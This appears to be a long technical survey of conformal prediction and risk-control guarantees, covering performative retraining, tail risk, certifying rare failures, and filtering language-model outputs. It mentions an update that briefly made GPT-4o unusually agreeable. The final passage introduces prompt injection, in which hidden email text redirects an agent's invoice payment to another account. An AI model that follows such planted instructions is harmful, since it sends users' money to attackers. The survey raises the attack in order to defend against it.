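*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers a model whose operator keeps retraining it on the data it helps to produce, until the model stops changing. Whether prediction sets can have guaranteed coverage at that point depends on the strength of the feedback, L. If two versions of the model differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most L times that amount in total variation distance.

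In the lending example, applicants have credit scores between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to everyone above a cutoff. L is how much a loan changes the chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 0.1 and the highest density is 2, L is 0.2. Moving the cutoff by 0.05 therefore changes the data by at most 0.01.

When L is below 1, feedback enlarges errors but doesn't make them grow without limit. A small error δ in the model changes the data by up to Lδ, retraining on those data adds another L²δ, and so on:

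δ + Lδ + L²δ + … = δ / (1 − L)

Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, it is four times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee coverage at the final point for every such population unless it may return sets that rule nothing out. More data wouldn't help, so the operator would have to weaken the feedback.

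These results apply to a system that is still changing. If the operator stops retraining and calibrates on fresh cases collected after the final model goes into use, the ordinary guarantee holds for the population the model has produced. In a test that combined real credit records with simulated reactions, coverage fell well below the 90% target as the reactions grew stronger when calibration used the old records. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh cases kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were wider.

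Fresh calibration may not be enough if the threshold itself decides who gets a loan, since a new threshold changes the data again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by starting from a threshold so cautious that it causes no loss, then relaxing it in steps. At each step they collect new cases and move to the most relaxed threshold for which

estimated loss + statistical margin + τ × size of the step ≤ permitted loss

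Here τ is an upper limit on how much the losses change per unit change in the threshold. Suppose the permitted loss is 10%, the estimated loss at the new threshold is 6%, the statistical margin is 2% and τ is 0.5. The threshold can then move by at most 0.04, because 0.5 × 0.04 uses up the remaining 2%. With high probability, the loss stays within the permitted 10% at every threshold along the way.

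The method depends on knowing τ, which Li and colleagues say is usually a matter of judgement about the application. If people react more strongly than the operator assumed, the guarantee fails. The cautious start can also be a problem. A bank that grants no loans learns nothing about who would have repaid them, so it would need repayment data from elsewhere.

### What has to be fixed and recorded

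A guarantee can stay in force only if somebody can tell whether the system in use is still the one they calibrated. A commercial model's name is not enough to establish this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*).

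They also analysed 69,600 readings of a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' responses to identify the configuration that produced them. The readings covered six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of versions with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough configuration.

A useful record therefore has to describe the system in more detail. The table combines Ristea and Mavroudis's list of components with what the conformal method requires.

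| Part of the system | What to record | A change that calls for new calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights, precision, temperature, serving software and hardware | The provider switches to lower precision |
| Context | System prompt, retrieved documents, tools and messages from other models | Another model's answers appear in the prompt |
| Filters and routing | Safety filters and the rules that send a request to one model or another | Simple questions go to a cheaper model |
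| Conformal method | Score, error level, threshold and calibration set | A developer replaces the score |
| Source of cases | Where and when the examples arose, and how the system's choices affect later ones | The system starts to choose its own inputs |

The record should also include the conditions the guarantee depends on. Doula and Mühlhäuser distinguish between a single known setting, a stable mixture of settings, and a setting that nobody can observe during use, because each needs a different kind of calibration.

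Users who reach a model over the internet can't inspect most of these parts, but they can watch for changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" many times and records the probabilities it gives for the first piece of its reply. A permutation test then compares the averages from two periods. In the paper's experiments, the test could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 of them.

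This method needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

Random variation in a model's outputs doesn't break exchangeability if it affects calibration and later use in the same way. Chauvin and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4.1's probabilities fluctuated between identical requests, partly because a provider processes many users' requests together. It is therefore safer to spread the calibration requests over several days than to send them all in one quiet hour.

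An alarm of this kind shows only that the model's outputs have changed. The user needs labelled cases to find out whether coverage has changed too. If the cases themselves haven't changed, the user can run the old calibration questions through the new system to get a new threshold without new labels. The questions must not be in the new model's training data, which is hard to verify if the user has already sent them to the company that trains it.

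## Can it certify that dangerous failures are rare?

Coverage counts every miss equally, however much harm it does. If the ranger's camera is used to guard a flock of sheep, leaving "wolf" out of a prediction set when a wolf is there could lead to the deaths of dozens of sheep, while leaving out "fox" when a fox is there would do almost no harm. Certifying a system's safety requires a limit on the harm its errors do, or on how often the worst ones happen.

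### Limiting a loss instead of a miss rate

Risk control replaces the miss rate with a loss, a number that the user assigns to each case according to how bad the output was. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the prediction set grows. Their rule picks the smallest threshold λ for which

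(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i at that threshold, and α is now the mean loss the user will accept.

Suppose the ranger gives a missed wolf a loss of 1 and any other missed animal a loss of 0.1, and accepts a mean loss of 0.1. With 19 calibration pictures, their total loss can be at most 1, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. Suppose only one of the 19 shows a wolf, and it scored 0.63. At a threshold of 0.63, the sets miss two other animals, with scores of 0.72 and 0.91, for a total loss of 0.2. Any lower threshold also misses the wolf, which raises the total to at least 1.2, so the threshold is 0.63. If every miss had a loss of 1, at most one miss in 19 would be allowed and the threshold would again be 0.72, as in split conformal prediction.

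The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the ranger also knows the loss on the new picture. She could then pick the smallest threshold at which the twenty losses average at most α. That threshold doesn't depend on the order of the pictures, and each picture is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new picture is at most α. She doesn't actually know the twentieth loss, so she uses the maximum possible loss, B, instead. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

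The argument fails for losses that can rise as the set grows, such as the share of wrong labels in the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. If the loss never rises as the set grows, the rule is fairly tight, since for independent data and losses that change smoothly with the threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid rule of this kind.

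One of their tests used images of polyps, which are growths in the gut. A neural network marked the pixels it classified as polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the loss on the other 781 images averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, but the standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points. If the spread was roughly symmetrical, the measured loss was above 10% in nearly half of the splits.

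### Adding a stated confidence

That spread is the same gap as the one between marginal and calibration-conditional coverage, but for losses instead of misses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes how to limit the mean loss of the single calibrated system with confidence 1 − δ, for independent data. The user calculates an upper confidence bound on the mean loss at each threshold, then picks the smallest threshold for which the bound is below α there and at every higher threshold. With Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is the average loss on the calibration set plus 3.9 percentage points. To certify a limit of 10%, that average would therefore have to be about 6.1% or less, though sharper inequalities allow a higher average.

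Trying many thresholds on the same data normally requires a correction, because one of them might pass by luck. This procedure needs none because the true mean loss never rises as the threshold goes up. It can therefore go wrong only if the confidence bound fails at the point where the true loss crosses α, which has probability at most δ.

Many useful losses rise and fall as a setting increases, and some systems have several settings to choose at once. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles both cases by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The user certifies a setting if the test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis. When the loss is either failure or success, the p-value is the probability of seeing as few failures as observed, or fewer, in n trials if the true failure rate were α.

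With 20 candidate settings, the standard Bonferroni correction divides δ by 20, which makes each test much harder to pass. The alternative is fixed-sequence testing, in which the user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually with the most cautious first. The user then tests each one at the full level δ and must stop at the first failure. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The user can choose any setting that passed. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, one parameter determines whether an input is too unfamiliar to answer, and another determines how many labels to return for the rest.

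### When a low average hides a disaster

All three methods, as people usually apply them, limit a mean, so the ranger's system could still miss every wolf, as with ordinary coverage. If one animal in 20 is a wolf, missing them all adds only 0.05 to the mean loss, which is below her limit of 0.1. She could raise the loss for a missed wolf to 100, but that would also raise the maximum B to 100. With fewer than 999 calibration pictures, the rule would then return every label.

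Measures of tail risk also express this concern, by giving more weight to the worst cases. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Entropic risk averages an exponential of the loss, so that large losses dominate, then converts the result back to the original scale. The table compares three imaginary polyp detectors.

| Detector | Mean loss | Mean loss in the worst tenth | Entropic risk (sensitivity 3) |
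|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of every polyp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Misses one polyp in 10 completely, and nothing else | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Misses one polyp in 1,000 completely, and nothing else | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The tail measures distinguish the first two detectors, which have the same mean. They are barely affected by the third detector's failures, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases is rare even among the worst tenth of cases.

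Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), tested two ways to control tail risk on polyp images from the same sources. An existing method keeps the tail risk within a limit on average over calibration sets. Huang's method places an upper confidence bound on the tail risk to keep it within the limit with a stated confidence. Each trial used 200 images to tune the method, 800 to calibrate it and 781 to test it. The aim was a tail risk of at most 0.2 in at least 80% of 1,000 trials.

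| Tail measure | Method | Trials within the limit | Median marked area, as a multiple of the polyp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | Holds on average | 65% | 7.98 |
| Worst tenth | Holds with confidence | 83% | 8.45 |
| Entropic risk | Holds on average | 58% | 1.74 |
| Entropic risk | Holds with confidence | 93% | 2.74 |

The existing method's results were consistent with its guarantee, which does not apply to any single calibration set. The extra confidence came with a small trade-off for the first measure and a large one for the second. Under either method, keeping the loss in the worst tenth of images down to 20% required marking an area about eight times the size of the polyp, which would be of limited use to a surgeon.

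Stricter tail measures also need far more data. Under the existing method's formula, a limit of 0.2 on the worst tenth requires at least 49 calibration images, because with fewer the method has to mark the whole image. The same limit on the worst thousandth requires at least 4,999 calibration images.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Ordinary coverage has the same problem. At an error level of 0.001, a user with fewer than 999 calibration examples gets sets that contain every possible answer.

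Suppose a developer runs a robot 999 times without a failure. Exchangeability implies that, before testing began, the chance of 999 clean runs followed by a failure was at most 1 in 1,000. Exchangeability alone doesn't limit the chance that the next run fails given that the first 999 were clean. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 runs must fail and each is equally likely to be the one, the runs are exchangeable, but after 999 clean runs the last is certain to fail.

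Independent trials rule out this extreme case and let the developer bound the robot's own failure rate. If that rate is p, the robot completes n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 999 runs, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.003, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, the smallest n for which (0.999)ⁿ is at most 0.05. If exactly one run fails, the developer needs about 4,740 runs in total.

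| Permitted failure rate | Fewest examples for a finite conformal threshold | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 billion | about 3 billion |

The numbers in the conformal column are about a third of those in the other column because the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets and gives no confidence level for the particular system being tested. Scoring each run by severity instead of pass or fail does not improve these numbers, because the highest finite threshold is the worst severity in the calibration set, and the next run can exceed it with probability up to 1/(n + 1).

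The failure rate in the last row is about the limit that aviation sets, per flight hour, for catastrophic failures. If each trial is an hour of operation, three billion trials take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing software this much is infeasible. They argued that running several independently written programs side by side would not help either, because the calculation for the combined system assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

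Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no view of a program's failure rate and then sees the program run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only about even. A thousand hours without failure are therefore good evidence that the program will survive the next few hours, but poor evidence that it will survive the next million. Conformal prediction uses the same trials, so it can't improve on this.

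### A driver warning calibrated on about 50 dangerous moments

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotics experiment and claims that 30 examples of danger are enough to guarantee that a warning system misses at most 5% of dangerous situations.

Their driver-alert system uses an existing model to predict where the surrounding vehicles will go, and warns the driver if the predicted distance to another vehicle is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they used the distances the model had predicted in recorded situations where another vehicle actually came too close. This is class-conditional calibration, with "dangerous" as the class. It uses no examples of safe driving, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how common danger is in the training data.

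Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of real driving data, with about 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration in one and about 50 in the other. Averaged over 100 random splits, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit. In the first dataset, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. They also tested the system on a robot arm that had to predict its own failed grasps. With missed warnings limited to 5%, it raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. When they replaced the arm's predictions with random numbers, the system still met its limit on missed warnings, but by raising false alarms on at least 90% of good grasps.

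They acknowledge that the guarantee is marginal, and argue that it suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, better than a company with a large fleet, whose warnings might all fail together. As evidence that this is unlikely in practice, they report that the missed-warning rate had a very low variance between splits, for example 0.0014 at a target of 6%. But that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation was 3.1 points. Some companies that calibrated this way would therefore miss two or three times as many dangerous situations as they intended.

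Their comparison with ordinary statistics is also too favourable to conformal prediction. They calculate that a guarantee with stated confidence needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted miss rate, while the conformal guarantee needs only about 1/ε. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 examples, but it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. An exact binomial calculation gives 59 dangerous examples, if the system detects them all, compared with 19 for the conformal guarantee. They are right that 30 are too few, since 30 detections out of 30 leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate. But tripling the data would usually be worth it for a guarantee about the system that drivers will use.

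This experiment shows where conformal methods can help with rare harm. Suppose one journey in 10,000 becomes dangerous and the system misses 5% of those cases. Danger without a warning then occurs on one journey in 200,000, and calibrating the warning took only dozens of examples. The one-in-10,000 rate must still be estimated by other means, and the calibration examples must resemble the dangers that drivers will meet.

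### Is conformal prediction the wrong tool for a failure rate?

Some robotics researchers have used Vovk's guarantee for a single calibrated system to certify failure rates directly. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that this gives no valid safety guarantee and that three papers from 2024 are incorrect. Their paper was on the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

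The method they criticize scores each trial run 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe. The prediction set for the next run is either "safe" alone or "safe or failure". Vovk's guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the set's coverage is at least 1 − E, where the user picks E in advance. If the set is "safe", it may seem to follow with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most E.

Coppola and Mazo reply that the true failure rate might be above E, in which case the set "safe" never has the required coverage. The guarantee still holds, but only because the calibration data produce the set "safe or failure", which contains every outcome, often enough. They write that the confidence level comes from "making trivial predictions sufficiently often".

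A larger example shows that this description is correct. With 2,995 runs, E = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the set is "safe" only if no run fails. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.002 has about a 0.25% chance of completing every run without failure. In the other 99.75% of cases, the developer gets "safe or failure", which is uninformative because it includes every possible outcome of the next run.

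But the same calculation limits how often the developer will certify a bad robot. Suppose she declares that the failure rate is at most E when the set is "safe", and declares nothing otherwise. She can be wrong only if the true rate b is above E and the set is still "safe", which happens when at most some fixed number J of the runs fail. The chance of this is

P(at most J failures at rate b) ≤ P(at most J failures at rate E) = δ

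because a worse robot is less likely to have so few failures. Her declarations are therefore false at most a share δ of the time, which is all that a confidence bound promises.

When exactly J runs fail, the paper's bound also equals the standard one, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the failure rate at which J or fewer failures would have probability δ. In the paper's main example, one of two trials fails, and the failure rate is at most E with confidence E². At 95% confidence, E is 97.5%, the same valid but useless bound that the Clopper–Pearson method gives.

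Coppola and Mazo conclude that the interval from 0 to E can't be a confidence interval because it doesn't contain b when b is above E. This seems mistaken, since any 95% confidence interval misses the true value for some datasets, and the 95% refers to how rarely that happens. One of the papers they criticize states that the conformal bound reduces to Clopper and Pearson's for pass-or-fail trials. They say they have disproved this, but for upper bounds the calculation above supports it.

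Their practical advice is still sound. The conformal guarantee alone is about coverage, so a claim about the failure rate needs the extra argument above. The conformal method also wastes information, because the developer has to choose J beforehand. If she planned for a clean record and one of the 2,995 runs fails, the method returns "safe or failure" and she has no certificate, while the Clopper-Pearson binomial interval still gives an upper bound of about 0.16%. For a fixed system and a plain count of failures, the binomial interval is simpler and never worse. Conformal methods are more useful when the developer has to choose a threshold as well as test it.

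### Why certificates fail more often than their stated rate

A confidence of 90% or 95% applies to all attempts at certification, including those that end without a certificate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) shows that the error rate can be very different among the certificates a user receives.

Their system chooses between a large model, a forest of 1,500 decision trees, and a small one, a single tree. A simple classifier sends each input to the small model if it predicts that the extra error will be tolerable. A violation is an input that goes to the small model and has more extra error than the user tolerates. The method uses about 300 calibration examples to search for a routing threshold at which the upper Clopper–Pearson limit on the violation rate is below α. If it finds none, it sends every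 input to the large model. The stated confidence is 90%.

Uddin and colleagues tried six tolerances on each of 35 datasets, which makes 210 attempts for each value of α.

| Permitted violation rate α | Certificates issued | Certificates with a measured rate above α | Share of certificates | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 7 | 21% | 3% |
| 20% | 66 | 8 | 12% | 4% |
| 30% | 82 | 6 | 7% | 3% |
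| 50% | 112 | 8 | 7% | 4% |

At the strictest level, α = 5%, the measured rate was too high for 36% of the certificates. The guarantee limits the last column to 10%, and its values are all well below that. But the second-to-last column is the one that matters to a user who has just received a certificate.

The two differ for the same reason that most positive results in screening for a rare disease can be false alarms. Suppose that 100 teams each seek a certificate, and that ten have a good enough system while the other 90 fall just short. With 90% confidence, up to nine of the 90 will pass by luck on average. If nine do, and all ten good systems pass too, nine of the 19 certificates are false, although only 9% of the attempts produced a false certificate. When the requirement is stricter, fewer systems deserve to pass, so lucky passes make up a larger share of the certificates. Uddin and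 colleagues give a similar explanation, saying that the cases at α = 5% were mostly borderline.

Some of the 36% may be measurement error. A certificate at that level needs at least 45 routed calibration examples without a violation. The test sets were the same size as the calibration sets, so some certificates were probably checked on only about 45 routed test cases. With that few cases, a system with a true violation rate of 4% would show a rate above 5% about a quarter of the time.

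The method also has a flaw. It starts with the least cautious threshold, which sends the most inputs to the cheap model, and tries stricter ones until one passes. Uddin and colleagues justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure has to stop at the first threshold that fails. Theirs continues past failures, so it gets many chances to pass by luck, and the proof no longer supports the 90% confidence. A valid version would start from a cautious threshold, chosen without looking at which calibration cases were violations, and relax it until the first failure. The low figures in the last column don't show that the flaw is harmless, because in many of the 210 attempts the cheap model was too poor for any threshold to come close to passing.

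The certificates were still much better than the alternatives. One alternative was to route an input whenever the classifier gave at least a 50% chance of acceptable error. At α = 10%, this exceeded the limit in 88% of cases. Ordinary split conformal prediction of the extra error exceeded it in 62%, because its guarantee covers all inputs taken together, while the routing rule selects those with the best predictions.

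A user can reduce the share of false certificates by requiring higher confidence. At 99%, the 90 weak systems in the example would produce about one false certificate instead of nine. The good systems would then need at least 90 clean examples instead of 45 to certify a 5% limit, and some of them would no longer pass. A user can also test each certified system again on fresh cases to check whether the first result was luck.

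## What can be guaranteed about the output of language models?

Split conformal prediction has to score every possible answer. This works when the choices are four animals or ten multiple-choice options, but a question answered in free text has no list of possible answers. "A fox", "a red fox" and "Vulpes vulpes" may all be right, and the number of wrong answers is unlimited.

Researchers have three main ways to get a guarantee about a language model's output. They can sample answers until the set probably contains an acceptable one, let the model decline to answer, or delete doubtful claims from a single response. In each case somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable or true, and the guarantee holds only by that standard.

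### Sampling a set of answers

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop with three thresholds learned from calibration prompts. Each response the model produces joins a set unless its quality score is too low or it adds too little to the responses already there. Sampling stops when a score for the whole set is high enough. The finished set contains at least one acceptable response at the chosen rate, but the user still has to work out which one.

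Some error levels can't be guaranteed, because a language model may never produce an acceptable answer to some questions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, point out that many earlier methods assume that the sampled answers always include an acceptable one. Their method uses the calibration set to estimate how often this assumption fails. Suppose that for 150 of 1,000 calibration questions, none of 20 samples is acceptable. Even a set of all 20 samples would then contain no acceptable answer about 15% of the time, so no threshold can give 90% coverage.

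They tested this with 20 samples per question on six sets of 4,000 questions, including medical and financial ones, and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually fell short of the target when the error level was below the estimated minimum, and it met the target when the error level was above that minimum. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each extra sample helped less than the last.

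By default, an answer was acceptable if another model rated its similarity to a reference answer at 0.7 or higher. This test is convenient but loose, because an answer that gives the wrong dose of the right drug can closely resemble the reference.

### Declining to answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) lets a model abstain by answering "I don't know". The model answers the same question several times and rates how similar its answers are. Its confidence is high if they agree. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) restates the rule, the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Risk control sets this threshold so that the rate of hallucinations (false or nonsensical answers) stays below α. On a dataset with long responses, the method abstained much less often than methods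 based on the model's own probabilities. On short trivia answers, the two approaches did about equally well.

The hallucination rate here is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, its rate is 10%, although half of its answers are wrong. A user who relies on the answers will care more about the share of answers that are wrong.

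Agreement between samples can also mean that the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Calibration accounts for this on average, because confident errors in the calibration set raise the threshold, but it can't identify which confident answers are wrong.

### Filtering claims

Abstention discards a whole response even if only one sentence in it is doubtful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) present methods that remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest.

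1. Collect the model's responses to n calibration questions and split each response into short claims that make sense on their own. A language model usually does the splitting.
2. Give each claim a score for how well supported it seems. Unlike a nonconformity score, a higher score here is better.
3. Label each claim true or false. For each response, find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims above it. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is true.
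4. Sort these n thresholds and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
5. In a new response, delete every claim that scores no higher than this threshold, and join the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose the ranger has a language model write notes on animals for visitors, and checks 19 of them by hand. One note, about wolves, makes five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
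| Wolves usually live in packs | 0.96 | yes |
| Wolves are the largest wild members of the dog family | 0.91 | yes |
| A litter usually has four to six pups | 0.78 | yes |
| The pups are born with their eyes open | 0.64 | no |
| Pregnancy lasts about nine weeks | 0.55 | yes |

The lowest threshold that works for this note is 0.64, which deletes the false claim and the true one below it. Each of the other 18 notes has its own threshold. With an error level of 0.1, the ranger takes the 18th smallest of the 19, say 0.80. If a later note has the same five scores, the filter keeps only the first two claims and deletes one false claim and two true ones.

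The guarantee follows from applying the queue argument to these thresholds instead of to scores. A new note also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, and with probability at least 90% that threshold is no higher than the 18th smallest. When that happens, every claim that survives in the new note is true.

This guarantee covers whole responses, so it is harder to meet for long ones. If each claim is true 95% of the time and errors are independent, only 36% of responses with 20 claims contain no error. The filter must delete enough claims to raise that to 90%. If just two of the ranger's 19 notes contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the threshold equals that score and the filter deletes every claim in every later note. The guarantee still holds because an empty note contains no false claims.

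Deleting claims can also make a response misleading. A filter might keep "this drug relieves pain" and delete a true warning about taking it with alcohol. Every remaining claim would be true, but the filtered response would leave the patient worse informed than the original.

### What is left after filtering

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested claim filtering on systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of reference documents. The experiments assumed perfect retrieval, so every question came with suitable material. The tasks were to write short biographies of 601 people from their Wikipedia pages, solve competition mathematics problems, and answer questions that people had typed into a search engine. The 13 open models ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

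The usual measure, the share of responses without a false claim, counts an empty response as a success. Suppose a filter empties 80 of 100 responses, and half of the other 20 contain a false claim. The measure is then 90%, which would meet a 90% target. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of responses that aren't empty (20% here) and the factuality of those responses alone (50%). They also measure how often a response contains enough correct information to answer the question. They calculate this separately for cases where the unfiltered response contained enough, so that they don't count a poor original response against the filter.

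At high target levels, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. With a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B preserved useful answers about as well as a model in the same family with 50 times as many parameters. On the biographies, a small model trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as the general language models or better, but on mathematics the filter kept more true claims when the language models did the scoring.

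Good reference material made responses more useful than filtering did. With it, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did. Reference material improves the response itself, which a filter can't do, but it provides no guarantee.

### New claims and planted errors

A filter also needs to be calibrated on responses like those it will filter. Changing the model that writes the responses can change the scores, as can different inference settings or messages from other models. Chen and colleagues calibrated once on 50 claims written by GPT-4 and once on the tested model's own responses to 50 questions. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality sometimes fell below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some scorers met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they kept few true claims and did worse with other models.

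The drop is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is hard to interpret. Fifty claims could come from far fewer than 50 responses, and the sample size in the theorem is the number of responses. Even with 50 responses and a 95% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across calibration sets.

They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. This test is severe because, if each response has ten true claims, replacing 10% of them adds an error to every response, and the filter has to catch nearly all of these errors to meet the factuality target.

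If the test responses contain planted errors, planting errors in the calibration responses too can restore the guarantee. With errors in 25% of the test claims, planting the same share in the calibration claims brought factuality back to the target, while planting 10% left it far below. But matching the share also produced many more empty responses, because the scores did not separate the planted errors well from true claims. The user would also have to guess the share in advance.

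### When a model decides what is true

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to label them. Two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the biographies to test the model. It agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%.

Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model, and it suggests that the model is no worse than a single student. But it also means that nobody has very reliable labels. Under the conformal guarantee, the judge would label every remaining claim true in 90% of responses. Errors by the judge add to the permitted 10%. If a filtered response has three claims, and each has a 5% chance of being false even though the judge accepts it, the guarantee for actual truth could fall from 90% to 75%.

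Not every error by the judge is harmful. If it labels true claims false, the threshold rises and the filter deletes more than it needs to. Instructing gpt-5-nano to label ambiguous claims false makes this type of error more likely. Agreement rates don't show which type of error is more common. To find out, a user would need careful people to check a sample of accepted claims, ideally against sources other than the reference text, because a claim that matches an outdated Wikipedia page also counts as true.

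In the study, the same model also splits the responses into claims, writes the planted errors, and judges whether an answer is useful, and it wrote the reference material for the mathematics problems. Any systematic weakness in the model could therefore affect several stages at once without showing up in the results.

### Certifying the start of a chain of reasoning

Deleting claims from the middle of a mathematical argument would leave steps that depend on missing ones. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the beginning and cuts off the rest. Another model gives each step a risk score, and the paper's method, CROP, keeps the steps before the first one that scores above a threshold. The loss is 1 if the kept steps include any that the dataset's annotators marked as an error, and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold can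 only keep more steps, so the usual risk-control rule limits how often an error gets through.

One problem in their tests concerns a boy with 90 trading cards, 40 of them "water" cards, who loses eight water cards and buys 14 others. The model correctly finds that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left. It then adds the 14 new cards to 90 without subtracting the eight he lost. That step scores 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two steps. A second model continues from there and correctly answers that 33% of his cards are now water cards.

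The main data were 2,819 chains of reasoning for arithmetic expressions and school word problems (the GSM8K dataset), and some comparisons used four other datasets. With a 5% limit, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in the arithmetic problems and 81.6% in the word problems. Accepting or rejecting each chain as a whole, with the same limit, kept 95.8% and 77.9%. CROP's advantage is modest, and the two figures for the word problems are uncertain enough that it may have no advantage there.

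Cheung and colleagues also had four models finish the certified beginnings. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, the final answers were between 1 and 5.5 percentage points more accurate than with the best alternative. In the other three they were about a point less accurate. For chains that had originally gone wrong, the comparison was with starting again from the question alone. Accuracy was about six points higher if the kept part was free of errors, but 20 points lower if it contained one. The guarantee permits such errors in 5% of cases, and in those cases using the certified beginning can give less accurate answers than starting without one.

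CROP doesn't certify the final answer or show that the model reached it by following the written steps.

### Certifying what an agent puts into a tool call

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by sending emails or making payments. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice, and hidden text in an email instructs it to send the money to a different account. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A filter that checks the payment as a whole may miss the changed account because the amount, date and description are normal.

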